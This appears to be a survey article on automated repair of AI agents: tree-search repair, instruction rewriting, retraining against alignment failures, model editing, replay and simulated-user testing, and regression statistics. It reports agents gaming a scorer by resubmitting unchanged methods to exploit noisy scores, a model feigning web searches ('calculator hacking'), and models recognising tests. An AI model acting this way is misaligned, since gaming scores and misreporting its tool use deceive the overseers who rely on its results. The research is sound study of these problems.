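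Dubey's experiment is closer to live use in this respect, because the checks that triggered each repair don't need the correct answers. Dubey used those only for grading.

### Searching through possible repairs

AgentTether makes its attempts one after another, but the system in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2027) explores several branches from the same failure. This system, MARS, repairs teams of agents working on research and web tasks. It can restore a saved state, or continue for four steps with or without a suggested fix. Each choice creates a new branch, and a language model scores the unfinished work from 0 to 1 using a checklist of 14 common failure patterns.

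To decide which branch to extend, MARS uses a standard formula that gives each branch c a priority:

priority(c) = Q(c)/N(c) + C × √(ln N(p) / N(c))

Q(c) is the branch's total score, N(c) is the number of visits to it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the branch's average score, so it favours branches that have scored well. The second is larger for branches with few visits, which keeps the search from settling on one branch too early. C sets the balance between the two terms, and Lu and Zhang use 1.41. The search ends when the judge awards a full score or after 75 rounds, and MARS returns the branch with the highest score.

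On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, a team using GPT-5.4-mini solved 35.8% of tasks without MARS and 60.0% with it. The best competing method reached 52.1%. Both of the higher figures include the tasks that the team had solved without help. MARS repaired about 38% of the tasks the team had failed, and between 21% and 28% with the three smaller models.

In MARS, the judge decides when to stop the search, so the search doesn't use the benchmark's verdict as AgentTether's does. But Lu and Zhang gave MARS only runs that the benchmark had already marked as failed, so it had no chance to break correct ones. They also didn't compare it with a plain retry, so we can't tell how many of the failures a retry alone would have fixed. Each repair also takes many tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, MARS used between 1.1 and 1.7 million per failed run, depending on how the team was organised.

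| Source | Supervised system | What triggered the repair | What ended it | Plain retry | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Tool-using agents | Code checks | One rerun | 16% | 45% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Banking agent, Qwen3.7-max | Benchmark verdict | Benchmark verdict, or three attempts | 26.5% | 59.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Banking agent, GPT-5.4 | Benchmark verdict | Benchmark verdict, or three attempts | 17.4% | 65.1% |
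| Lu and Zhang | Agent teams, GPT-5.4-mini | Benchmark verdict | Judge's score, or 75 rounds | Not tested | About 38% |

In the three rows that include a plain retry, repair with diagnosis fixed at least twice the share of failures that the retry did. The repair rates in the last column can't be compared across rows because the tasks, models and numbers of attempts differ.

### Changing the instructions

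A lasting repair changes how the agent handles later requests. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a runtime for self-healing agents, also called VIGIL, which can rewrite part of an agent's instructions. The runtime reads up to 500 recent log entries and uses fixed rules to label each event with an "emotion", such as anxiety for a delay or relief for a success. The labels are only scores for how well the agent's work is going, and they fade with a half-life of 12 hours. VIGIL then sorts the labeled events into strengths, opportunities and failures, and writes new rules for the agent.

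VIGIL can edit only a marked section of the instructions, and it cancels the edit if any character in the protected section has changed. For program code, it writes a proposal and doesn't edit the files. The safeguard on instructions protects the wording of a rule but not how the model applies it, because the model reads both sections together. For example, a new rule about delivery dates could change how the refund assistant applies a protected rule about fairness to customers.

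Cruz tested VIGIL on one synthetic reminder agent with a log of 12 events. In all 12, the agent had announced success before the reminder service confirmed it. After changes to both the instructions and the code, premature announcements fell to zero and the average delay dropped from 97 seconds to 8.

This shows that the parts of VIGIL can work together, but not much more. Cruz reran the agent under the same conditions, so the test couldn't reveal harm to other kinds of request. Cruz also didn't rerun the unchanged agent for comparison, and changed the instructions and the code together, so we can't tell which one helped. A person had to start each cycle. When one of VIGIL's own diagnostic tools crashed, VIGIL suggested a correction, but someone had to apply it.

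### Retraining the model

A supervisor can also change the model itself by training it on new examples. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that does this for safety failures with little human involvement. The largest test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten kinds of undesirable behaviour:

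- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in the data that the model is processing (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
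- concealing uncertainty.

The models under repair were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents couldn't see the benchmark questions or use a stronger model to write the training examples.

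Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents worked to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each one. With two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two shares. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4, while 0.8 and 0 give 0, so a method scored 0 if it left any benchmark unimproved.

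The side-effect check covered general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This catches large losses but can miss smaller ones if the intervals overlap. A company running the refund assistant would need a stricter test, because a repair that made the assistant fail on even 1% of the cases it used to handle correctly could lose almost all of its benefit.

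For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. Training against several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

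The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude and took part in the research, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

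Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reason. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to owe something to luck. The comparison does show that agents can search many more candidates, at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

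Some agents tried to exploit that luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of the 39 were resubmissions of this kind. Dubey's control is designed to remove the same retry luck. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

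Another experiment comes closer to a supervisor repairing a system more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. A solution did not qualify if it made any of the ten failures significantly worse, or if it made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. In this experiment, however, Petri was both the target of the search and the final test, so there was no independent check on the result.

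The study first appeared under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title fits the evidence better. The agents need benchmarks that measure the failure, so they can't work on one that is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that for tasks that are hard to judge, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss. The refund assistant's failure is easier to measure if the shop has enough conversations where the correct decision is known.

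### Side effects of editing a model's knowledge

Model editing is a more targeted way to change weights. A supervisor could use it to correct a single fact, such as a return period that has changed from 30 days to 14, without retraining the model on thousands of examples. Some researchers try to prove in advance that such an edit will stay within set limits, but the common methods rely on tests after the edit is made.

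The tests show that damage from edits accumulates. In *ManiEdit* (2026), 100 edits with either AnyEdit or RECT, two existing methods, reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three basic language tasks to almost zero. A third method took 500 edits to do the same. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that two other well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, fail after 2,000 edits. A supervisor that made one edit a day would reach 100 edits in just over three months.

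A possible explanation is that a small change to the weights can have large effects. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), some directions in a model's internal representations carry very weak signals, so even a slight disturbance there is large in relative terms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the loss of general ability to repeated disturbance of the strongest directions in the weight matrices. The two accounts locate the weakness in different places, but they could both be true.

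Newer methods hold up over more edits. ManiEdit kept the model's general abilities close to their original level for 500 edits, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that protects the strongest directions for up to 20,000. Both results come from the methods' own developers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that applying many edits together also does less damage than applying them one by one. Failures turn up one at a time, so a supervisor would naturally fix them that way, but it may be better to collect corrections and apply them in batches.

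The usual tests can miss serious damage. They check whether the edited fact changed, whether the model gives the new answer to rephrased questions, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to the level of guessing, even though the edits still had a success rate of 100%.

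Testing general knowledge would catch those three, but not a subtler problem that Anand found in another model. After 1,000 cautious edits, the model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places. Anand then gave it passages that contradicted facts it had learned, none of which had been edited, and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the one in the passage. This preference varied widely across facts before the edits, but the spread was 36% smaller afterwards. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to decide which documents to believe.

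Chen and colleagues also used MMLU as one of their three tests for side effects. Their repairs trained behaviour rather than editing facts, so they may not cause the same damage, but MMLU would not have detected it if they did. The refund assistant relies on a similar ability whenever a customer's account conflicts with the order record.

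## How is a repair tried out on a copy of the system?

A repair can do damage in conversations that nobody thought to check. A supervisor can look for that damage before it reaches customers by trying the repair on a copy of the system, either a digital twin or a replay of past work. The results are only as reliable as the copy, and an AI agent is harder to copy than most software.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents. Simple software tests work only if the tester can control the software's surroundings with fixed inputs and stand-in services. But an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses, and can drift as the agent's memory and tasks change. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with behaviour over time.

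### What the copy needs

For the refund assistant, the copy needs six parts.

| Part | What the copy needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version and settings in service | The provider may have updated or withdrawn that version |
| Instructions | The exact text, with and without the new sentence | Very little |
| Tools | An order lookup that answers, and a payment tool that moves no money | The stand-in may never fail or time out as the real tool does |
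| Memory | What the assistant had stored before the conversation | Later entries may reveal how the case ended |
| Data | The order record and refund policy as they stood that day | Today's record may show that the shop has already paid |
| Users | Someone to answer the assistant's questions | Nobody can copy a customer |

A team can build such a copy in three main ways. The cheapest is to replay recorded traffic. Another is to build mock versions of the tools and have a language model play the customer. The most expensive is a full parallel deployment, in which a second complete assistant receives a copy of every incoming message, while its replies go to a log and its payments to a copied ledger. This tests the repair on current requests, but it costs about as much to run as the live assistant. Customers also see and respond to only the live assistant's replies, so the comparison becomes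 doubtful once the two assistants' replies differ.

### Replay, and where it stops working

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of replay. "Narrate" replay steps through a record without running anything. In "mock" replay, the agent reasons again with a new model or new instructions but receives the recorded tool results. The supervisor can then compare the old and new runs step by step, along with their final verdicts. "Live" replay repeats the original plan against the real systems, where the results may differ because the world has changed. Live replay would be a poor way to test a repair that involves refunds, since it could pay the customer twice.

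Counterfactual replay changes one step of a recorded run and lets everything after it run afresh. DoVer used it to test a diagnosis, and a supervisor can use it to test a repair:

1. Restore a recorded conversation to the point just before the refund decision, with the order record as it stood then.
2. Add the new sentence to the assistant's instructions.
3. Let the assistant continue and record its decision.
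4. Do the same without the new sentence, and compare the two decisions.

Like Dubey's plain rerun, the fourth step is needed to distinguish the repair's effects, good or bad, from chance differences between runs.

Mock replay alone can't test the refund repair, which is meant to make the assistant look up the delivery date. The assistant didn't do this in the recorded conversations, so the recordings contain no result for the lookup. The copy therefore needs a working order database with the data from that day.

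Customers' replies are a harder problem. Suppose that in the recording the assistant asked when the parcel came, and the customer answered "last Tuesday". The repaired assistant looks up the date itself and asks whether the whole order arrived, so "last Tuesday" no longer makes sense as an answer. If the test feeds it in anyway, the assistant may get confused, and the repair will look bad because of a reply no customer would have given. The recording may also lack information the test needs. A customer whose order came in two parcels may never have mentioned the second one because the old assistant gave them no reason to, so the recording can't show whether the repaired assistant would handle it correctly.

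Recorded replies are therefore safe to use only until the assistant does something the customer would notice. After that, the tester can either stop and score the changed reply alone or have a simulated customer take over.

### Building a simulated customer and business

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for testing repairs to a real AI agent. The agent handles customer service in seven regions for Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The team repairs the agent's model by retraining it on its own confirmed failures, and each retrained version has to work through 559 simulated cases.

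In one kind of case, the order record shows a delivery but the customer has received nothing. The simulation splits the case into four parts and keeps them separate:

- The simulated customer, played by a language model, knows only that the food hasn't come. It can dispute the delivery only after the agent mentions it or a message on the screen shows it.
- The business simulator holds the order record and carries out lookups, refunds and cancellations. It also runs a virtual clock, so that a refund review can finish while the customer waits.
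- The agent has its usual instructions and tools, and learns about the case by asking and looking things up.
- The scoring rules stay hidden until the run ends. They check that the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the business records in the right state.

The separation prevents two kinds of false success. A simulated customer who knew the right outcome might reveal it to the agent, and a business simulator that knew it might advance the order without any action by the agent. The agent's claims also don't change the simulator's records, so if it tells the customer that a refund has gone through without issuing one, the records will show no refund. This avoids the problem that Advani's judges had with such claims.

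Each retrained version faces the same starting conditions and scoring rules, but the conversation can go differently each time. Scoring the outcomes caught at least one bad repair, in which a training method produced a model that handed conversations to a human in the first turn. Inspectors found faults in only 1.88% of its runs because it had done so little, but it passed only 15.1% of the cases.

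### GuardedAct: a sandbox for repairs to cloud services

A supervisor also needs a rule for turning the result of a simulation into a decision. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose one called GuardedAct. The system it repairs is a cloud application made of many small services, not an AI agent, but a language model suggests the repairs. GuardedAct works in four phases:

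1. It collects a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements of load, memory, response times and errors.
2. The language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from a fixed set of five types, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration.
3. A sandbox simulates each repair. Every service has a stub, a small stand-in program that replays the last five minutes of measurements. The simulator applies the repair to one stub, passes the effects along the dependency map for 60 simulated seconds and records the harm to other services.
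4. A gate runs the repair if it seems safe enough to undo, and otherwise sends it to a person.

The simulation gives each repair a a blast radius B:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three steps of the one under repair. Here, w(s) is the share of traffic that s carries, scaled from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute that s spends degraded after repair a. A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points or its 99th-percentile response time (the time within which it answers 99% of requests) rises by more than 50%.

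Suppose a restart degrades a service with a weight of 1 for 15 seconds and another with a weight of 0.4 for 30 seconds. The blast radius is 1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The gate then calculates the rollback confidence, RC:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a))

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed during the current incident. r(a) is a reversibility score between 0 and 1, which Cai and colleagues set for each type of repair using 30 labelled recoveries. By default, a repair runs automatically if its RC is at least 0.6.

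A restart has a reversibility of 0.10, so at half the maximum blast radius it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person. A configuration rollback has a reversibility of 0.90, so even at the maximum blast radius it scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90 and runs.

| Type of repair | Reversibility | Runs automatically if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
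| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of the maximum |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% |
| Draining a service | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |

The formula has a serious weakness, because Bmax comes from the current list of candidates. If the list contains only one repair, B/Bmax equals 1 and RC equals r, so the simulation has no influence on the decision. A lone restart goes to a person even if it would barely disturb anything, and a lone configuration rollback runs even if it degrades every nearby service in the simulation.

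A bad suggestion can also make the others look safer. The restart, with a blast radius of 0.45, scores 0.10 by itself. If the language model adds a second repair with a blast radius of 2.25, the restart's blast radius is only a fifth of the maximum, so the restart scores 0.82 and runs, even though its effects haven't changed. GuardedAct could avoid this by dividing each blast radius by a fixed maximum, perhaps taken from the 50 past incidents that Cai and colleagues already use to label repairs as low, medium or high risk. That would help little with configuration rollbacks, because their high reversibility score almost cancels the blast radius.

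### What the sandbox achieved

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a benchmark social-network application with 30 running components. They injected each of five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak or a wrong setting, 100 times. A trial counted as a recovery if the application was healthy again within five minutes. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

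| Method | Recovery | Collateral damage | Average time to recover | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Language model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The sandbox added about eight seconds per action. Limiting the language model to five types of repair, without any simulation, cut collateral damage from 25.6% to 14.2%, which was more than half of the total reduction. The sandbox, the gate and the human reviews together account for the remaining reduction of nine percentage points.

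It is also unclear how much of the recovery rate is due to the software, since Cai and colleagues don't explain how they counted actions that were escalated to a person. If each trial involved one action, the 87.4% must include escalated cases, because recovery without them could not exceed 65%. The problem is larger at a threshold of 0.9, where people received 80% of the actions and 65% of trials still recovered. On the same assumption, at least 45 of every 100 trials would have recovered after an escalation.

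The recovery times make it doubtful that GuardedAct waited for a real reviewer. It took 8.8 seconds longer on average than the version without a sandbox, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those. If 35% of the actions had waited just one minute for a person, the average would have risen by about 21 seconds. The average may leave those cases out, the experiment may have treated approval as instant, or GuardedAct may have run another repair from the list when it escalated one. Until this is clear, the 87.4% shouldn't be read as the rate at which GuardedAct repairs faults without help.

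Two other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with only 5% of actions still going to people. Removing the gate should only let through that remaining 5%, yet it reportedly cut recovery by 14 to 20 points from its normal level. The study also reports a harm rate below 4% for thresholds from 0.55 to 0.70, but collateral damage of 5.2% at 0.6. It may define the two measures differently.

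The most useful part of GuardedAct for AI agents is probably its order of events, in which the language model proposes a repair and separate software tries it before anything reaches the live system. The simulation transfers less well. A dependency map can predict which services a restart will slow down, but no such map exists for the conversations that a new sentence will affect, so the supervisor has to run the model to find out. That is easier than GuardedAct's task in one respect, because the supervisor can run the same model that is in service, whereas GuardedAct replaces every service with a stub.

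### Sending a rejected repair back

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that repairs industrial process plants, again not AI systems. One language-model agent chooses a route from the faulty state to a safe one, and another turns the route into commands, such as opening a valve or lowering a temperature setting. A simulation of the plant then runs the commands with the fault present. The supervisor returns a doubtful repair to the language model with the reason for the rejection, whereas GuardedAct passes it to a person.

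A validation agent checks the result, mainly against fixed rules, such as whether the plant stayed within its safety limits and recovered in time. If a check fails, the supervisor names it in its next request to the planning or command agent. In the reactor tests, a fixed safety procedure took over if the revisions reached the limit of five. Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures even if the plant kept working, so their success rates are easier to interpret than GuardedAct's.

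They ran each fault ten times with each of two small models.

| Plant and fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, all five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| – degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| – faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chemical reactor, all three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| – stuck cooling valve | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

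(The published totals for the mixing plant are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, presumably because they include ten runs without a fault.)

Sending a rejected plan back with criticism helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-4o-mini. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two revisions and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, but never after a plan was rejected. With the degraded pump, it kept switching on the main pump even though the chosen route had ruled that out. Vyas and colleagues conclude that rejection and feedback can correct passing mistakes but not a systematic misunderstanding. A supervisor should therefore treat repeated rejections as a reason to question its diagnosis, or to stop.

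The whole process took about 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and the model, which is fast enough for slow industrial processes and for changes to a refund assistant. But the test was an easy one because the plants were simulations too, so the twin was never compared with a real plant. The twin can also test a repair only against faults that someone has already modelled.

### How well replay predicts live behaviour

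The main objection to all these methods is that the copy differs from the live system. OpenAI has measured this difference for replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They generated only that one reply, which avoids the problem of outdated user replies. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the team ran the same checks on live conversations to test the predictions. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

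The replays were good at predicting large changes. For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. (The 92% covers only the types of misbehaviour that both methods measured. Across all 20 types, the replays were right 84% of the time.)

Small changes were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with the simple assumption that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model. The replays came closer to the actual rate for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less, so they showed no advantage overall. This matters because most repairs change a system much less than a new model does.

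The replays underestimated one behavior, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in service, a method any supervisor could use. The model and users now matched the live ones, so any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the replay environment, such as its tools and settings. That difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

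The refund shop can do the same before testing any repair. It knows the live assistant gets 2% of conversations wrong. If the unrepaired assistant gets only 0.5% wrong on the copy, the copy is missing something that causes failures. The shop should also compare the repaired and unrepaired assistants on the copy, rather than comparing the repaired one with the live assistant, because some of the copy's errors will affect both versions equally.

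OpenAI describes replay as a general technique that could measure any property of a deployed model, which would include wrong refunds. But the refund assistant depends on its tools, and OpenAI found tools hard to reproduce. In a separate test, the team used about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees and had a language model invent the tool results. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the team gave the simulator more to work with:

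- the original session
- the program code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

This shows that simulated tool results can look real, at least to a model of the same family as the simulator, but not that they are correct. An invented delivery date could look ordinary and still lead to the wrong refund, so a shop with a real order database should use a copy of it.

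Another advantage of replay over handwritten tests is that the model is less likely to recognise it as a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations. On this and two related measures, the results for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for live traffic.

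Recordings also go out of date, so recent conversations are probably the better choice. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. A replay can reveal only failures that its sample contains, so the number of replays also matters.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

A test that continues past the first changed reply depends on its simulated customers, and the evidence on how closely they resemble real ones is less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people. Both groups played the customer with the same agent in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. The language models behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, and complained less when the conversation went wrong.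 The models that rated the agent afterwards were often more generous than the people.

Cooperative simulated customers could hide the regression that the refund shop should worry about most. A simulated customer with two parcels is likely to explain at once that the second came late, and the repaired assistant can then decide correctly. A real customer may not know that this matters and may not mention it, in which case the assistant sees one delivery date in the record and refuses the refund.

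In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a repair could pass the test and still fail some groups more than others.

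A nine-point error is large for a shop whose problem affects only 2% of conversations. Testing both versions of the assistant with the same simulated customer should remove part of this error. The rest depends on how the simulated customer reacts to the repair's specific changes and will not cancel out.

The usual checks on simulators may not reveal such a bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three sets of checks detected it. A supervisor's test also compares agents, one with the repair and one without. If the model that wrote the repair also plays the customer, it might favour its own work.

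The Keeta agent's simulated results can be compared with results from real customers, which is rare. After its simulated test, each version handled some of the live traffic while the existing agent, based on GPT-5.4, handled the rest. Jiang and colleagues compared the share of customers who gave each agent four or five stars.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated runs with a confirmed fault | Satisfaction compared with the existing agent |
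|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| Repair 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
| Repair 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| Repair 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| Repair 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| Repair 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |

The pass rate was a poor guide to customer satisfaction. The version that passed the most cases still scored 3.1 points below the existing agent on satisfaction, and the version that customers liked best had passed fewer cases than the three versions before it. All six versions passed between about 520 and 533 of the 559 cases, so a few cases could change their order. The rate of confirmed faults matched satisfaction somewhat better, although it fell sharply after the first repair while satisfaction got worse.

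The live figures are uncertain too, because few customers leave a rating, neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, and the software around the model changed between versions. These results can't prove that the simulation is bad, but they give little reason to rely on its pass rate alone. Jiang and colleagues call their simulator "a modeled world, not a digital twin" and haven't yet measured how closely it matches production.

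### Validating the simulator

A simulator is more software to build, test and keep up to date. It can include only the failures and connections its builders know about. In 2017, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command meant to remove a few servers from the company's S3 storage service. The command removed too many, including servers that other parts of S3 needed, and caused a major outage. A simulator based on the written procedure would have shown the removal of a few servers causing no trouble, unless its builders had anticipated the mistake and its consequences. GuardedAct has the same limit because it assumes its dependency map is complete.

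The live system also changes while the simulator stays the same. A new tool, a different refund policy or a busy holiday season can make last month's simulator misleading, so one successful check isn't enough.

Running the unrepaired system on the copy is a good start, but the comparison with live traffic should cover more than the failure rate. Jiang and colleagues list user behaviour, conversation length, the order of tool calls and the kinds of failure. The supervisor can also record its prediction for each repair and compare it with what happened after release, as Williams and colleagues did with new models. Past mistakes can be used to test the copy itself. For example, if the shop once had to withdraw a sentence that made the assistant refuse valid refunds, it can put that sentence back into the copy. If refused refunds don't increase, the copy isn't fit to test the next repair.

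## How much testing shows that a repair does no harm?

Even with a faithful copy of the system, someone has to decide how many conversations to run on it and which results are good enough to release the repair. The test has to show whether the failure is gone and whether anything else broke. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers judge software patches. They recommend reporting the two results separately, because a patch can pass the test that reproduces the failure and still break something elsewhere.

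For the refund assistant, the second question matters more. In the opening example, the repair fixed 100 failures a day but broke 98 successes, 1% of the 9,800. In general, if a repair fixes a share f of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes, the number of errors each day changes by:

change = 9,800 × b − 200 × f

There are 49 correct conversations for every failure, so even a perfect repair (f = 1) does more harm than good if it breaks more than about 2% of the successes. The shop also has to measure b far more precisely than f, because an error of half a percentage point amounts to one conversation a day in f but 49 in b.

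The shop therefore needs two samples. A random 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 failures, too few to estimate f. A few hundred known failures are enough for that, but checking whether the repair does harm takes thousands of conversations that went well.

### How many clean replays are enough?

Suppose the shop replays 300 correct conversations with the new sentence, and all still come out right. The repair may still break conversations outside the sample. If it breaks a share p of all correct conversations, the chance that n independent replays all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. It is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

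| Replays, with no regressions | 95% upper bound on the regression rate | Broken conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 294 |
| 300 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Three hundred replays without a regression are therefore barely enough to rule out the repair that adds 98 errors a day. With 3,000 replays, one regression raises the upper bound on the regression rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%.

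The rule assumes that the replays are independent. Replaying 300 conversations ten times each doesn't give 3,000 independent cases, and neither does taking ten conversations from each of 300 customers. Lonkar (2026) warns in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that treating several cases from one user session as independent understates the uncertainty. The shop can avoid this by sampling customers and using one conversation from each.

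A random sample can also miss a rare kind of conversation. If conversations about orders sent in two parcels make up 0.5% of the 9,800, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains none. A repair that broke every one of them would fail 49 customers a day and could still pass the test. The shop should test these conversations separately if it has reason to think the repair affects them. Some errors are also too serious to average with the rest. A repair that occasionally paid out £10,000 by mistake would hardly change the error rate, so Lonkar recommends a separate hard limit for rare, catastrophic events.

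### Comparing both versions on the same conversations

The most efficient comparison runs the assistant with and without the repair on the same inputs, because some conversations are harder than others and pairing removes that source of variation. Here is an invented result for 1,000 random conversations:

| | Right with the repair | Wrong with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 976 | 4 |
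| Wrong without it | 12 | 8 |

The repair fixed 12 conversations and broke four, which reduced the errors from 20 to 12. Only these 16 conversations help show which version is better. If the repair had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more of the 16 would be improvements about 4% of the time. The estimated gain is 0.8 percentage points, give or take 0.8. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 1,000 conversations, the margin would have been 1.1 points. The table also gives the number of regressions, which can't be worked out from NVIDIA's two accuracy totals for its router.

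A conversation that goes wrong after the repair isn't necessarily a regression, because a model's output varies from run to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example from its author's own evaluation tool. One configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run of each, but after three runs of each the lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero. One task that had seemed to improve by 0.300 showed no difference.

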